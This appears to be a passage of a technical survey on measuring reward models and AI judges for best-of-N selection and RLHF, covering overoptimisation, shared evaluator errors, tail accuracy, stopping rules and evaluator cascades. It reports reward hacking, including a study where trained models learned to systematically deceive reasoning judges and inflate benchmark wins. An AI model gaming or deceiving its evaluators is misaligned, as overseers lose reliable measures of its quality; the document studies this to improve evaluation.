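A successful search shows that a failure exists, but not that it is common. Suppose a search finds a kind of bad answer that outscores every good one, and the starting model writes it once in a billion attempts. Best-of-1,000 would sample it about once in a million runs.

Training could make it common. A model that gives such answers half the time and otherwise behaves as before has a KL divergence from the starting model of

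½ log(½ / 10⁻⁹) + ½ log ½ ≈ 9.7 nats,

which is far less than the 150 nats in some of the runs by Coste and colleagues. Whether training would get there is another matter, because it can reinforce only the answers that the model actually samples. It would need a path of gradually higher-scoring answers that leads to the bad ones. The same finding can therefore be negligible for best-of-N and serious for training.

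The developer should report the search effort, the gain in score and the loss in quality together so that readers can interpret the finding. Effort includes the number of attempts, the computation, and whether the search had access to the evaluator's scores. Bukharin and colleagues needed about 192 GPU hours to train each attacking model. A failure that takes this much directed search is less urgent for an ordinary user than one that appears in the first hundred samples, but it may matter just as much if people will deliberately try to fool the evaluator.

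The size of the gain in score determines whether selection would pick the answer. Against ordinary candidates, an answer with a median score wins best-of-4 only 12.5% of the time and best-of-64 almost never, whereas one at the 99.9th percentile wins best-of-64 94% of the time. Bukharin and colleagues' strict criterion requires only an above-average score, so even a 100% success rate doesn't mean the answers would win a large best-of-N.

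The size of the loss in quality distinguishes harmful errors from harmless ones. The synonym replacements that succeeded by the standard criterion reversed the evaluator's ranking of two answers, but none produced a very bad answer with a high score. An evaluator that makes many such errors could still select good answers.

A report of an unsuccessful search needs the same details. Finding no failures in n samples limits the failure rate to about 3/n only if the samples were drawn at random from the outputs in question. A directed search gives no such limit, because it may have missed the failures.

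### Errors shared with the gold evaluator

All these tests can miss errors that the gold evaluator shares. Suppose the tested evaluator's score is quality plus a shared error and an error of its own, all independent and normally distributed with standard deviations σ_q, σ_c and σ_e. The gold evaluator makes the same shared error. For each extra point of score, true quality rises by

σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_c² + σ_e²),

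but the gold score rises by

(σ_q² + σ_c²) / (σ_q² + σ_c² + σ_e²).

With σ_q = 10 and both errors at 5, the winner of best-of-64 scores 28.7 points above average. The gold evaluator measures a gain of 23.9 points, but the real gain is 19.1. If the shared error has a heavy tail or is larger for bad answers, the gold score may keep rising while quality falls.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured this effect by using other reward models to score the answers that one reward model had picked with best-of-N. Models that shared the first model's pretraining scored these answers higher than models with different pretraining, and the gap didn't disappear with larger models. A gold evaluator should therefore at least have different pretraining and preference data from the evaluator being tested.

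Optimised outputs may fool even the gold judge. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its ratings. Models trained against judges that gave a score directly showed the familiar pattern of rising rewards and falling gold scores. Models trained against reasoning judges had very high gold scores, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that these models had learned a systematic way to deceive the judge instead of answering well.

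The deception also worked on other judges. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge. Neither the gold score nor the benchmark revealed the problem. Liu and colleagues had already added instructions to the judges' prompts to prevent manipulation. The reasoning judges had also learned from the gold judge's reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses.

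The story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues has a milder version of this uncertainty. The gold judge's ratings peaked higher with judges that gave direct verdicts than with reasoning judges in seven of eight comparisons. But the gold judge also gave direct verdicts, belonged to the same Qwen3 family, and had supplied the training labels. In one case, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line, a repetition that a judge comparing two stories at a time can easily miss.

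Raychev and colleagues checked part of the result with a different, larger Qwen3 judge. It preferred the stories from training with direct judges in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%), which neither confirms nor contradicts the gold ratings. To estimate the win rate to within 5 points, a developer needs about 385 independent comparisons, preferably by people. These comparisons should include answers from the starting model, the peak checkpoint and the final checkpoint.

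## Whether the measurements predict results

Developers measure an evaluator to predict how well selection or training with it will work. Several groups have tested this by measuring many reward models, then using each one to select answers or train a language model. Average accuracy predicted the results of best-of-N fairly well and those of training less well. Accuracy at the top of the ranking has not yet been shown to predict results clearly better, but the direct comparisons have selected from only a few candidates at a time.

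### Ten reward models as each other's ground truth

In an early controlled study, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same Llama model on the same preference data, but randomly reversed a different share of the labels for each. Any of the ten could serve as the gold evaluator for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. They measured each tested model's pairwise accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of labelled pairs, and optimised against that model with best-of-1,280 and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm) without a KL penalty.

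The outcome was the gain in gold score divided by the gain from optimising against the gold evaluator. For best-of-N, this is the recovery. Spearman's correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO.

Accuracy could therefore identify clearly bad reward models, but models with similar accuracy often had quite different outcomes. Overoptimisation also varied with the gold evaluator. The gold score hardly fell as selection became stronger when the gold evaluator was trained on unreversed labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every tested model when 15% of the evaluator's training labels were reversed. Normally distributed errors that were independent of quality would not have caused such a fall.

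The correlation also depends on how much the reward models differ. When Wen and colleagues trained reward models on increasing amounts of the data, accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well than it did for models of different sizes. They suggest that the accuracies were too similar, which would be another case of restriction of range. A correlation of 0.75 across very different reward models doesn't mean that you can use accuracy to pick the best of several similar ones.

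### Which comparisons predict best

Some pairs of answers make a more predictive test than others. Wen and colleagues sorted the answers to each prompt by gold score, then drew the better and worse answer of each test pair from different parts of that order. Accuracy best predicted best-of-N results when the better answer came from the middle and the worse one from lower down. It best predicted PPO results when the better answer came from near the top and the worse one from the middle. They attribute this to PPO optimising harder and so producing better answers, which the reward model then has to tell apart.

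The PPO result supports testing evaluators on excellent answers. The best-of-N result seems to count against this, because best-of-1,280 takes 72% of its picks from the top 0.1% of evaluator scores. But Wen and colleagues sorted answers by true quality, not by evaluator score, so a test limited to excellent answers would miss a terrible answer that the evaluator ranks first. Their finding is about how good the test answers should be and doesn't settle which evaluator scores a developer should check.

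Another result weakens the case for testing an evaluator on the system's own answers. When all the test answers came from the model that Wen and colleagues were optimising, the correlation for best-of-N was 0.64. It was 0.68 to 0.70 when they all came from one of three other models, and 0.75 with RewardBench's original mixture. For PPO, the model's own answers gave the highest correlation of the five sets, at 0.65. Benchmark answers may therefore be good enough for ranking reward models before best-of-N, but they can't give the success rate a particular system will achieve, which is what an audit estimates.

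Wen and colleagues then collected five answers to each prompt and compared several measures by how well they predicted the outcome:

| Measure | Correlation with best-of-1,280 outcome | Correlation with PPO outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one pair per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, all pairs from five answers | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Spearman's ρ within each prompt | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| NDCG | 0.66 | 0.66 |
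| Recovery, best-of-5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Using five answers instead of two improved the predictions slightly. NDCG and recovery emphasise the top of the ranking, but they did no better than measures that weight the whole ranking equally. This is weak evidence against measuring accuracy at the top, because the top answer in a pool of five is a fifth of the ranking. A defect in the top 0.1% of scores has only 0.5% of its full effect at N = 5, so none of these measures could have detected it.

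For a fixed total number of test answers, it was usually better to have more answers per prompt than more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. When Wen and colleagues instead fixed the labelling budget, simulated as a number of noisy pairwise comparisons, extra answers per prompt improved predictions for best-of-N, with quickly diminishing returns, but made no significant difference for PPO.

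Accuracy may predict the PPO outcome better when a KL penalty restrains training. The correlation between the two was 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, compared with 0.48 without a penalty. But in the main experiment, the correlation for the same reward models was 0.61 without a penalty, so much of this difference could be chance.

### Human votes after training

Wen and colleagues used reward models as ground truth, whereas Frick and colleagues tested whether measurements of a reward model predict how much people like the language model it helps to train. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of nine reward models, they built a training set by pairing the answer it scored highest on each prompt with one from a randomly chosen rank. They then trained a copy of the Llama model on each set with direct preference optimisation, and Chatbot Arena users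 compared the resulting models without knowing which was which.

After 12,190 votes, the nine trained models had ratings between 1172 and 1216, with margins of error of about 10 points. The starting model was rated 1178. Four of the nine reward models produced a model rated slightly below the starting model, although the differences were within the margin of error.

Ordinary pairwise accuracy on human votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of up to 0.77. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for that figure is about 0.2 to 0.95. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues used each reward model's accuracy in its weaker prompt categories instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

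Two other measures were poor predictors of the ratings after training. How well a reward model ranked 20 language models had almost no correlation with those ratings. Such rankings average over many answers, so they hide the errors on individual answers that affect training. The RewardBench score had a negative correlation with the ratings, but Frick and colleagues had deliberately chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, and this narrow range of scores could have weakened or distorted the relationship.

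Measures taken from best-of-N curves also predicted the ratings less well than accuracy did. This may reflect the training method, which used a fixed set of the starting model's answers and never sampled new ones in search of a higher score. Frick and colleagues expect measures from the curves to be more useful for methods with a greater risk of overoptimisation. The gap between correctness and what voters like can't easily explain why accuracy predicted better, because both kinds of measure were calculated from the same right-or-wrong answers.

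### RewardBench 2 and training with PPO

*RewardBench 2*, whose questions resemble a small best-of-N, reports how well its scores predict actual best-of-16 results. It used 113 reward models to select from 16 answers to each question in seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result on these tests was 0.87. The best predictor of results on a test was often the score on benchmark questions about a related skill. For example, scores on the mathematics questions strongly predicted results on the mathematics and coding tests.

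This is the strongest evidence that a general accuracy benchmark can predict best-of-N performance. However, the reward models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation, and N = 16 is mild selection pressure.

PPO gave very different results. The authors trained the same model once with each of 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tests, which was 54.1 before training. Very weak reward models gave poor results. Among the well-matched ones with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, a higher benchmark score brought no clear benefit. All of these produced models that scored close to 60.3, the average for a model trained on the same preferences with direct preference optimisation.

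Compatibility with the trained model mattered more than benchmark score. Results were much worse when the reward model was built from a different base model than the model being trained, or when it was trained on a different set of prompts. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores did not help.

The paper reports the best checkpoint for each reward model across several training settings, which limits what the PPO experiment can show about overoptimisation. Reward models with similar peaks could still differ in how far quality falls afterwards, as the judges did in the story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues.

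### Benchmarks designed around overoptimisation

Some researchers attribute benchmarks' weak predictions of training results to the choice of answers in the benchmarks. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), which compares reward models with evaluation metrics, lists *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) among studies that attribute the weak link to limitations of the reward models. For example, a reward model may have learned to reward an incidental feature of good answers, and training then produces more of that feature without the quality.

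*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, an earlier paper by most of the same researchers, presents RewardMATH, a benchmark that compares one correct solution with many incorrect ones. RewardMATH scores had a strong positive correlation with the results of models optimised against the reward models, while RewardBench scores had only a weak one. The paper recommends keeping correct and incorrect solutions as similar as possible in other respects. The solutions in RewardBench's mathematics pairs differed in answer format, which alone revealed which one was correct.

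These results suggest that some failures blamed on average accuracy come from the test set. A developer who has only pairwise accuracy can make it more predictive by choosing harder and more varied wrong answers.

### An audit of 65 combinations

*Whether or Where?* provides the most direct test of accuracy among the highest-scored answers. It audited 13 reward models on five tasks, using the 32 answers per prompt that Frick and colleagues had collected. For each of the 65 combinations of model and task, it calculated the tail excess of the four highest-scored answers, which is how much more often they were correct than the average answer to the same prompt.

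The tail excess was negative in only six combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. The audit also tested the cross-fitted limit on N described earlier, which applied whenever the tail excess was negative. The table gives tail excess and gains over N = 32 in percentage points.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairwise accuracy | Tail excess | Best N | Gain from limiting N (95% interval) |
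|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 (12.8 to 20.2) |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 (13.2 to 21.3) |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 (3.0 to 11.9) |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 3.9 (0.1 to 7.8) |
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 (2.4 to 9.3) |

The average gain over these six combinations was 9.2 points. Over all 65 combinations it was 0.85 points, because the audit left N at 32 in most of the others. After a correction for multiple tests, the gains for Starling, InternLM2-7B, Nemotron and Eurus remained statistically significant.

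A softer remedy did about as well. It kept all 32 answers and picked one at random, favoring higher-ranked answers. This gained 9.2 points on the six combinations and 0.68 points overall. The audit was therefore useful mainly for finding the problem, since a developer could choose either remedy.

For four of the six reward models, the best N was 1, meaning a random answer was better than any selection. These four models scored incorrect programs above correct ones in more than half of all pairs, so ordinary pairwise accuracy would have revealed the problem. Eurus was the only model for which selection clearly helped at first and then did harm.

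The paper compared tail excess and pairwise accuracy as warnings by testing how well each predicted where a limit on N would help. Each combination contributed two tests, one for each half of the prompts, making 130 in all. A limit clearly helped in nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA (a set of difficult science questions). Tail excess had an area under the ROC curve of 0.983, where 1 is perfect.

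Pairwise accuracy scored 0.972, which was 0.012 lower than tail excess. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.003 to 0.042, so the data are not enough to conclude that tail excess is better. Average precision, which is more informative when positive cases are rare, was 0.83 for tail excess and 0.75 for pairwise accuracy, but the interval for that difference also included zero. Both measures were weak predictors of the size of the gain, with Spearman correlations of about 0.25.

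The nine positive tests came from only a few reward models, so they are far from independent. The choice of slice also mattered slightly. With the top two answers instead of the top four, the area for tail excess was 0.972, the same as for pairwise accuracy. A measure that used only the spread of the highest scores, without any labels, had an area of 0.355, which is worse than guessing, so a developer can't use the score distribution in place of labels.

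These results weaken the practical case for a separate measure of accuracy at the top, at least at N = 32. They are less informative about larger values of N. Four answers out of 32 make up the top eighth of the ranking, which matters most when N is around 8. When N is that small, an evaluator that is inaccurate on the top eighth will usually have poor average accuracy too.

The failures also depended on which model wrote the answers. For all six reward models, tail excess on MBPP+ was positive for some writers and negative for others. A figure that combines the writers can therefore hide a failure that affects only one of them. With answers from Claude 3 Haiku, Eurus lost 17.8 points between its best N and N = 32, compared with 5.9 points for all four writers together.

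The incorrect programs with the highest scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and slightly more likely to be valid Python, define the required function and include documentation. They were also less likely to contain examples or checks. The comparison doesn't prove that these features caused the high scores, but it suggests what reviewers should look for in the top-scored answers.

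A reward model with a negative tail on one task can still be useful for another. InternLM2-7B had one of the worst results in the audit, but the chat model trained with it ranked third of nine in the experiment by Frick and colleagues. Nemotron also failed on code, and its chat model ranked last. A coding defect may have little effect on chat users' votes because they ask about many things besides Python.

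### Reward variance and slow training

A perfectly accurate reward model is the best possible choice for best-of-N, for any N. It doesn't guarantee efficient training, which also depends on the gaps between the scores the model gives.

Suppose two reward models rank four equally likely answers in the same order. One scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the other scores them 0.24, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.27. Best-of-4 picks the same answer with either model. Training makes answers more likely in proportion to how far they score above average, so the second model's scores, which have a hundredth of the variance, provide a signal a tenth as strong.

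Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this slows training down. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores of answers that the model in training is likely to write. The time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts. If variance is a hundred times smaller, this minimum time is about 4.6 times as long. The result holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's own score. It assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, which real training only approximates.

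Razin and colleagues prove that, in a simpler model of training, learning can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks nearly every pair of answers wrongly. Learning is fast with the inaccurate model if it scores a single excellent answer much higher than all the others. Training then quickly makes that answer common, so the order of the other answers hardly matters.

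Multiplying every score by ten would fix the example with four answers, but it would not help if a reward model used most of its range to separate answers that the language model almost never writes. Reward variance therefore depends on the language model too, and a reward model that trains one language model quickly may train another slowly. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another.

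Their main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with a strong reward model as the gold evaluator. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from other sources. For a sixth, they moved the gold evaluator's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

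| Share of prompts with the model's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold order with compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the gold score significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training data, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold score, while accuracy on the model's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. An average of reward variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

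The five ordinary reward models are in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the model's own answers, so comparing them can't show which of the two mattered. The artificial sixth model separates the two because it has perfect accuracy but very low variance. Its result shows that variance can matter a great deal, but the negative correlation for accuracy doesn't prove that accuracy is usually unhelpful.

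The five ordinary models do show the risk of relying on answers from other sources. Those with high accuracy on such answers but low accuracy on answers from the model being trained were poor at training it and tended to cause overoptimisation. Wen and colleagues likewise found that testing on the model's own answers was the most predictive for PPO.

Accuracy also becomes more important as training continues. In the first few passes through the data, some less accurate reward models raised the gold score faster than the gold evaluator did. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under those reward models and sometimes fell. High variance therefore helps when training is short, but more accurate reward models typically reached the same gold score at a lower KL divergence, meaning the model changed less for the same gain in true quality.

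Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions and found that moderately accurate reward models gave better results than the most accurate ones. Reward variance might explain part of this. The reward models that gave the best results had more variable scores than the most accurate ones on relevance and completeness, but less variable scores on factual accuracy.

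The evidence for the paradox is weak. As ground truth for judging the results, Chen and colleagues used other reward models that were only 70% to 78% accurate, hardly better than the most accurate reward models they tested for training (69% to 77%). They also tried many reward models and highlighted the one with the best result, which may have been partly luck. Their experiments covered one dataset and one type of reward model.

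### The pressure at which average accuracy fails

At small budgets, average accuracy on the right task is often enough to predict results. It predicted most of the differences between reward models at N = 16, and at N = 32 it identified the failures on code about as well as tail excess did. *Whether or Where?* also tested four reward models on two sets of math problems, with the question included in the input as usual. Their pairwise accuracy was between 71% and 81%, and none of the eight combinations had a statistically clear decline up to N = 256. The largest observed fall was 0.7 percentage points.

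Measured accuracy predicts results less reliably when the sampling budget is larger or training is stronger. At N = 1,280, Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how much quality fell. Yano and colleagues found a large fall in accuracy on some problems by N = 8,192. Results after training also depend on reward variance and on any mismatch between the reward model and the language model, and no measure of ranking accuracy can fully capture these effects.

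None of these experiments shows whether measuring accuracy at the extreme top would have predicted the failures better. To test that, researchers could take real reward models with the same average accuracy, label enough answers in the top 0.1% of each one's scores, and compare their best-of-1,000 results. If the reward models with better top slices didn't give better results, the labels would be unrepresentative or too few, because the quality curve determines the result of best-of-N exactly. It is still unknown how often real evaluators with good average accuracy have top slices bad enough to justify the effort of finding them.

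## Acting on the measurements

When an audit finds that some of the highest-scoring candidates are poor, the easiest response is to select less aggressively and leave the evaluator unchanged. Adding a second evaluator or repairing the first takes more work, but it can also recover good candidates that less aggressive selection would miss.

### Setting the pressure from labels

A developer who has labelled a pool can estimate V(N) and choose the N with the highest value. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, automates the choice. It converts evaluator scores into quantiles and solves

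∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

for N. The left-hand side is the slope of V(N), so the solution is the budget at which extra candidates stop helping. For evaluator A it is 9.46, which rounds to 9, the best budget found earlier. The method assumes that V(N) has at most one turning point, so it is worth plotting the whole curve as well.

HedgeTune can also tune a softer form of selection, which draws N candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the candidate's score quantile. With λ = 0 the scores have no influence, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. At the best λ, score and true quality have zero covariance among the selected candidates, so favouring high scores more strongly would not improve true quality.

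Khalaf and colleagues tested soft selection on 60,000 answers to one prompt. Their artificial evaluator was accurate except in the top 5% of its scores, where a higher score meant lower quality. From about N = 50 upward, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N with the same N. But a developer with labels could have lowered N instead, so a fairer comparison would be with best-of-N at its best N. With evaluator A, soft selection from a very large pool reaches an average true quantile of at most 0.815, slightly below the 0.824 of best-of-9. The audit of reward models on Python problems also found little difference between limiting N and softening selection.

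Both remedies lose good candidates along with the bad ones. Evaluator A ranks the best candidates in the pool directly below its ten terrible ones, and gentler selection usually picks a candidate ranked below both groups.

### Stopping early without labels

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs only the evaluator's scores. It applies their crossover scale n*, the approximate point where the top incorrect score catches up with the top correct one, to each prompt separately:

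1. Draw and score at least 32 candidates, because the approximation behind n* is unreliable for fewer.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores. This gives a higher group with mean μ_h and standard deviation σ_h, and a lower group with μ_l and σ_l.
3. Treat the higher group as the correct answers and the lower group as the incorrect ones.
4. If the lower group has the wider spread, calculate n* = exp( (μ_h − μ_l)² / (2(σ_l − σ_h)²) ). If it doesn't, keep sampling.
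5. Once the number of candidates drawn reaches n*, stop and return the one with the highest score. Until then, draw another and go back to step 2.

For example, if the groups have means of 6.0 and 4.2 and standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.8, n* is e^4.5, or about 90. A system with a planned budget of 1,000 would stop there if later fits gave similar values.

The third step is an assumption, and it was wrong in 11.1% of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined, because incorrect answers had the higher average score. Most of these mistakes are harmless. If the incorrect answers also have the wider spread, the higher-scoring group is the wider one and sampling continues as usual. The mistake is harmful when correct answers have the lower average but the wider spread, because the rule may stop sampling before accuracy recovers at large N. This pattern occurred in 1.39% of cases.

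Stopping only when the group means differ by at least 1.0 would lower that figure to 0.40%, but it would also lower the share of cases where stopping could help, from 71% to 57%. But a gap of 1.0 means different things for different reward models. For Llama 3 8B's answers to competition mathematics problems, the scores of correct answers had a standard deviation of 0.9 with the Allen Institute's model and 7.3 with Skywork's Llama-based model.

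The table shows accuracy with a planned budget of 8,192 candidates. The "hacking" columns cover only the problems that Yano and colleagues classified as reward hacking.

| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, stopping | Hacking, N = 32 | Hacking, no stopping | Hacking, stopping | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
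| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen Institute | 34.3% | 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule saved a fifth to a third of the samples with almost no loss in overall accuracy. On the hacking problems, it recovered less than half of the accuracy lost beyond N = 32, partly because n* is usually well above the best budget. A fixed limit of N = 32 would do better on those problems, but it would lower overall accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

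Part of the saving is possible without the rule. With the Skywork Qwen3-8B model, ordinary best-of-N using the same average number of samples would be about 39.2% accurate, by interpolation, compared with 39.4% for the rule. The rule's advantage is larger with the Allen Institute's model, where it is 35.0% accurate, compared with about 34.2% for best-of-N.

### Softer selection from the shape of the scores

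Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, keep the full budget but change how strongly selection favours high scores, again without labels. They rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 and examine the K = √N highest scores for each prompt. The Hill estimate, a standard statistic for the shape of a tail, is

κ = (1/K) · Σ log[ (1 − r₍K+1₎) / (1 − r₍ᵢ₎) ], for i = 1 to K,

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th highest score. A large κ indicates that many scores lie close to the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail, which is different from the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier, where a few scores lie far above the rest.

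The estimate sets a parameter α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median κ across prompts. The system then picks a candidate with score r with probability proportional to

[1 + (α − 1) · r/λ]^(1/(α−1)).

These weights are nearly exponential when α is close to 1 and linear when α = 2. With λ = 0.1, for example, a candidate scoring 0.9 is about 55 times as likely to win as one scoring 0.5 under exponential weights, 1.7 times as likely under linear weights, and 2.5 times as likely for a prompt with the median κ. Selection therefore favors higher scores less strongly on prompts where many answers score near the maximum.

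Hsu and colleagues tested the method with three language models and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, up to N = 1,024. Best-of-N and exponential weights typically improved and then declined, while linear weights levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than linear weights and did not decline afterwards. It did similarly well on general instructions, where another reward model served as the gold evaluator.

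The Hill estimate is noisy for small pools. At N = 50 it uses only seven scores, which gives a standard error of about 38% of κ. Scores that form several clusters can also distort it, although the stopping rule by Yano and colleagues requires two clusters.

A more basic difficulty is that when many scores are near the maximum, the answers may be overrated or they may be good. On an easy prompt, most answers may deserve a high score, in which case caution brings no benefit. In *Whether or Where?*, the spread of the highest scores did worse than guessing at predicting failures. That statistic differs from κ, but the result is a good reason to test any label-free rule on a labelled sample before relying on it.

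### A second evaluator for the top 1%

A developer can score every candidate with a cheap evaluator and pass the highest-scored ones to a better, more expensive evaluator, instead of selecting less aggressively. If the second evaluator costs 50 times as much per candidate and receives only the top 1%, the two stages together cost 1.5 times as much as the cheap evaluator alone. Using the expensive evaluator on every candidate would cost 50 times as much.

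Suppose a pool of 100,000 candidates contains 10,000 good ones. The first evaluator's top 1,000 contain 600 good candidates and 400 bad ones, so its precision is 60%. In ordinary validation, a second evaluator accepts 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. The result of applying it to the top 1,000 depends on whether it also rejects those 400 bad candidates.

| Share of the 400 bad candidates accepted | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Precision |
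|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no shared errors) | 540 | 40 | 93% |
| 50% | 540 | 200 | 73% |
| 90% | 540 | 360 | 60% |
| 95% | 540 | 380 | 59% |

The second stage multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by the acceptance rate for good candidates divided by the rate for bad ones. If the two rates are equal, the second stage doesn't improve precision, and if it accepts bad candidates at a higher rate than good ones, it lowers precision.

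Ordinary validation would barely reveal the problem. Even if the second evaluator accepts 90% of those 400 bad candidates, its acceptance rate over all 90,000 bad candidates in the pool is only 10.4% instead of 10%. The developer therefore has to validate the second evaluator on candidates that the first one passed. If experts label a random 200 of the 1,000, about 80 will be bad, which is enough to estimate an acceptance rate of 10% or 90% to within about 7 percentage points.

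Real evaluators share errors of this kind. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a cheap judge's mistakes with those of a possible fallback judge. When the cheap judge was most confident but wrong, the second judge repeated 80.5% to 92.8% of its errors, depending on the dataset. On every dataset with ordered ratings, this share was higher for the most confident verdicts than for the others. The paper studied systems that keep the first judge's confident verdicts and send the doubtful ones to another judge. Confidence in a verdict isn't the same as a high score, but the result suggests that adding a second judge may correct few of the first one's most confident mistakes.

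Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated, just as labelling several answers to one prompt helps less when the answers' quality is correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas with independent errors they would all have been wrong on less than one item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten was worth about 3.5 judges, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

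Adding checks can eventually lower precision, because the errors that survive each check are the hardest to catch. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each answer its own fixed chance of passing a check. In its example, the first check passes 67% of correct answers and 30% of errors. The fifth passes 75% of the remaining correct answers and 74% of the remaining errors, so it barely improves precision. The sixth passes 76% and 78%, so precision falls.

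The audit can also show how many candidates the first stage should pass. If evaluator A passes only its top 1%, the second evaluator receives the ten worst candidates in the pool and has no good ones to choose from. If A passes its top 2%, the second evaluator also receives the ten best, which should be easy to separate from the ten worst.

### Refining the criteria at the top

Repairing the evaluator requires examples of the distinctions it misses. Zhang and colleagues did this with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4.1-mini checked which criteria each answer met. An answer's score was the share of criteria it met, weighted by importance.

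A rubric that covers only the basics gives two strong answers the same score. To refine it, Zhang and colleagues scored a set of answers from other models, took the two with the highest scores, and asked GPT-4.1 what distinguished them. GPT-4.1 then added or changed criteria to reflect the difference. These steps could be repeated with the new top two. In one medical example, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a requirement to mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met.

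Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics refined with pairs of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ("good") and from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro ("great"). Another version took its great answers from a more diverse set of models. They measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. Pairs from Qwen3-8B served as the high range, and pairs from its base model served as the low range. They then trained the base model with each kind of rubric and compared the trained models with Qwen3-8B, again using GPT-4.1 as the judge.

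| Rubric | Accuracy, high range | Accuracy, low range | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

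The most informative comparison is between one good pair and one great pair. The great pair gave higher accuracy in the high range, slightly lower accuracy in the low range, and a higher win rate in all three domains. This supports the theory that accuracy among strong answers matters more for training, although the gap in low-range accuracy is small enough to be noise.

Even after refinement, the best rubric identified the better of two strong answers 49.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues counted ties as wrong, so this may not be worse than guessing. If a fifth of the pairs were ties, for instance, the rubric would have been right on 61.5% of the rest. But a rubric can't choose between answers it scores equally, and four rounds of refinement left much of that problem in place.

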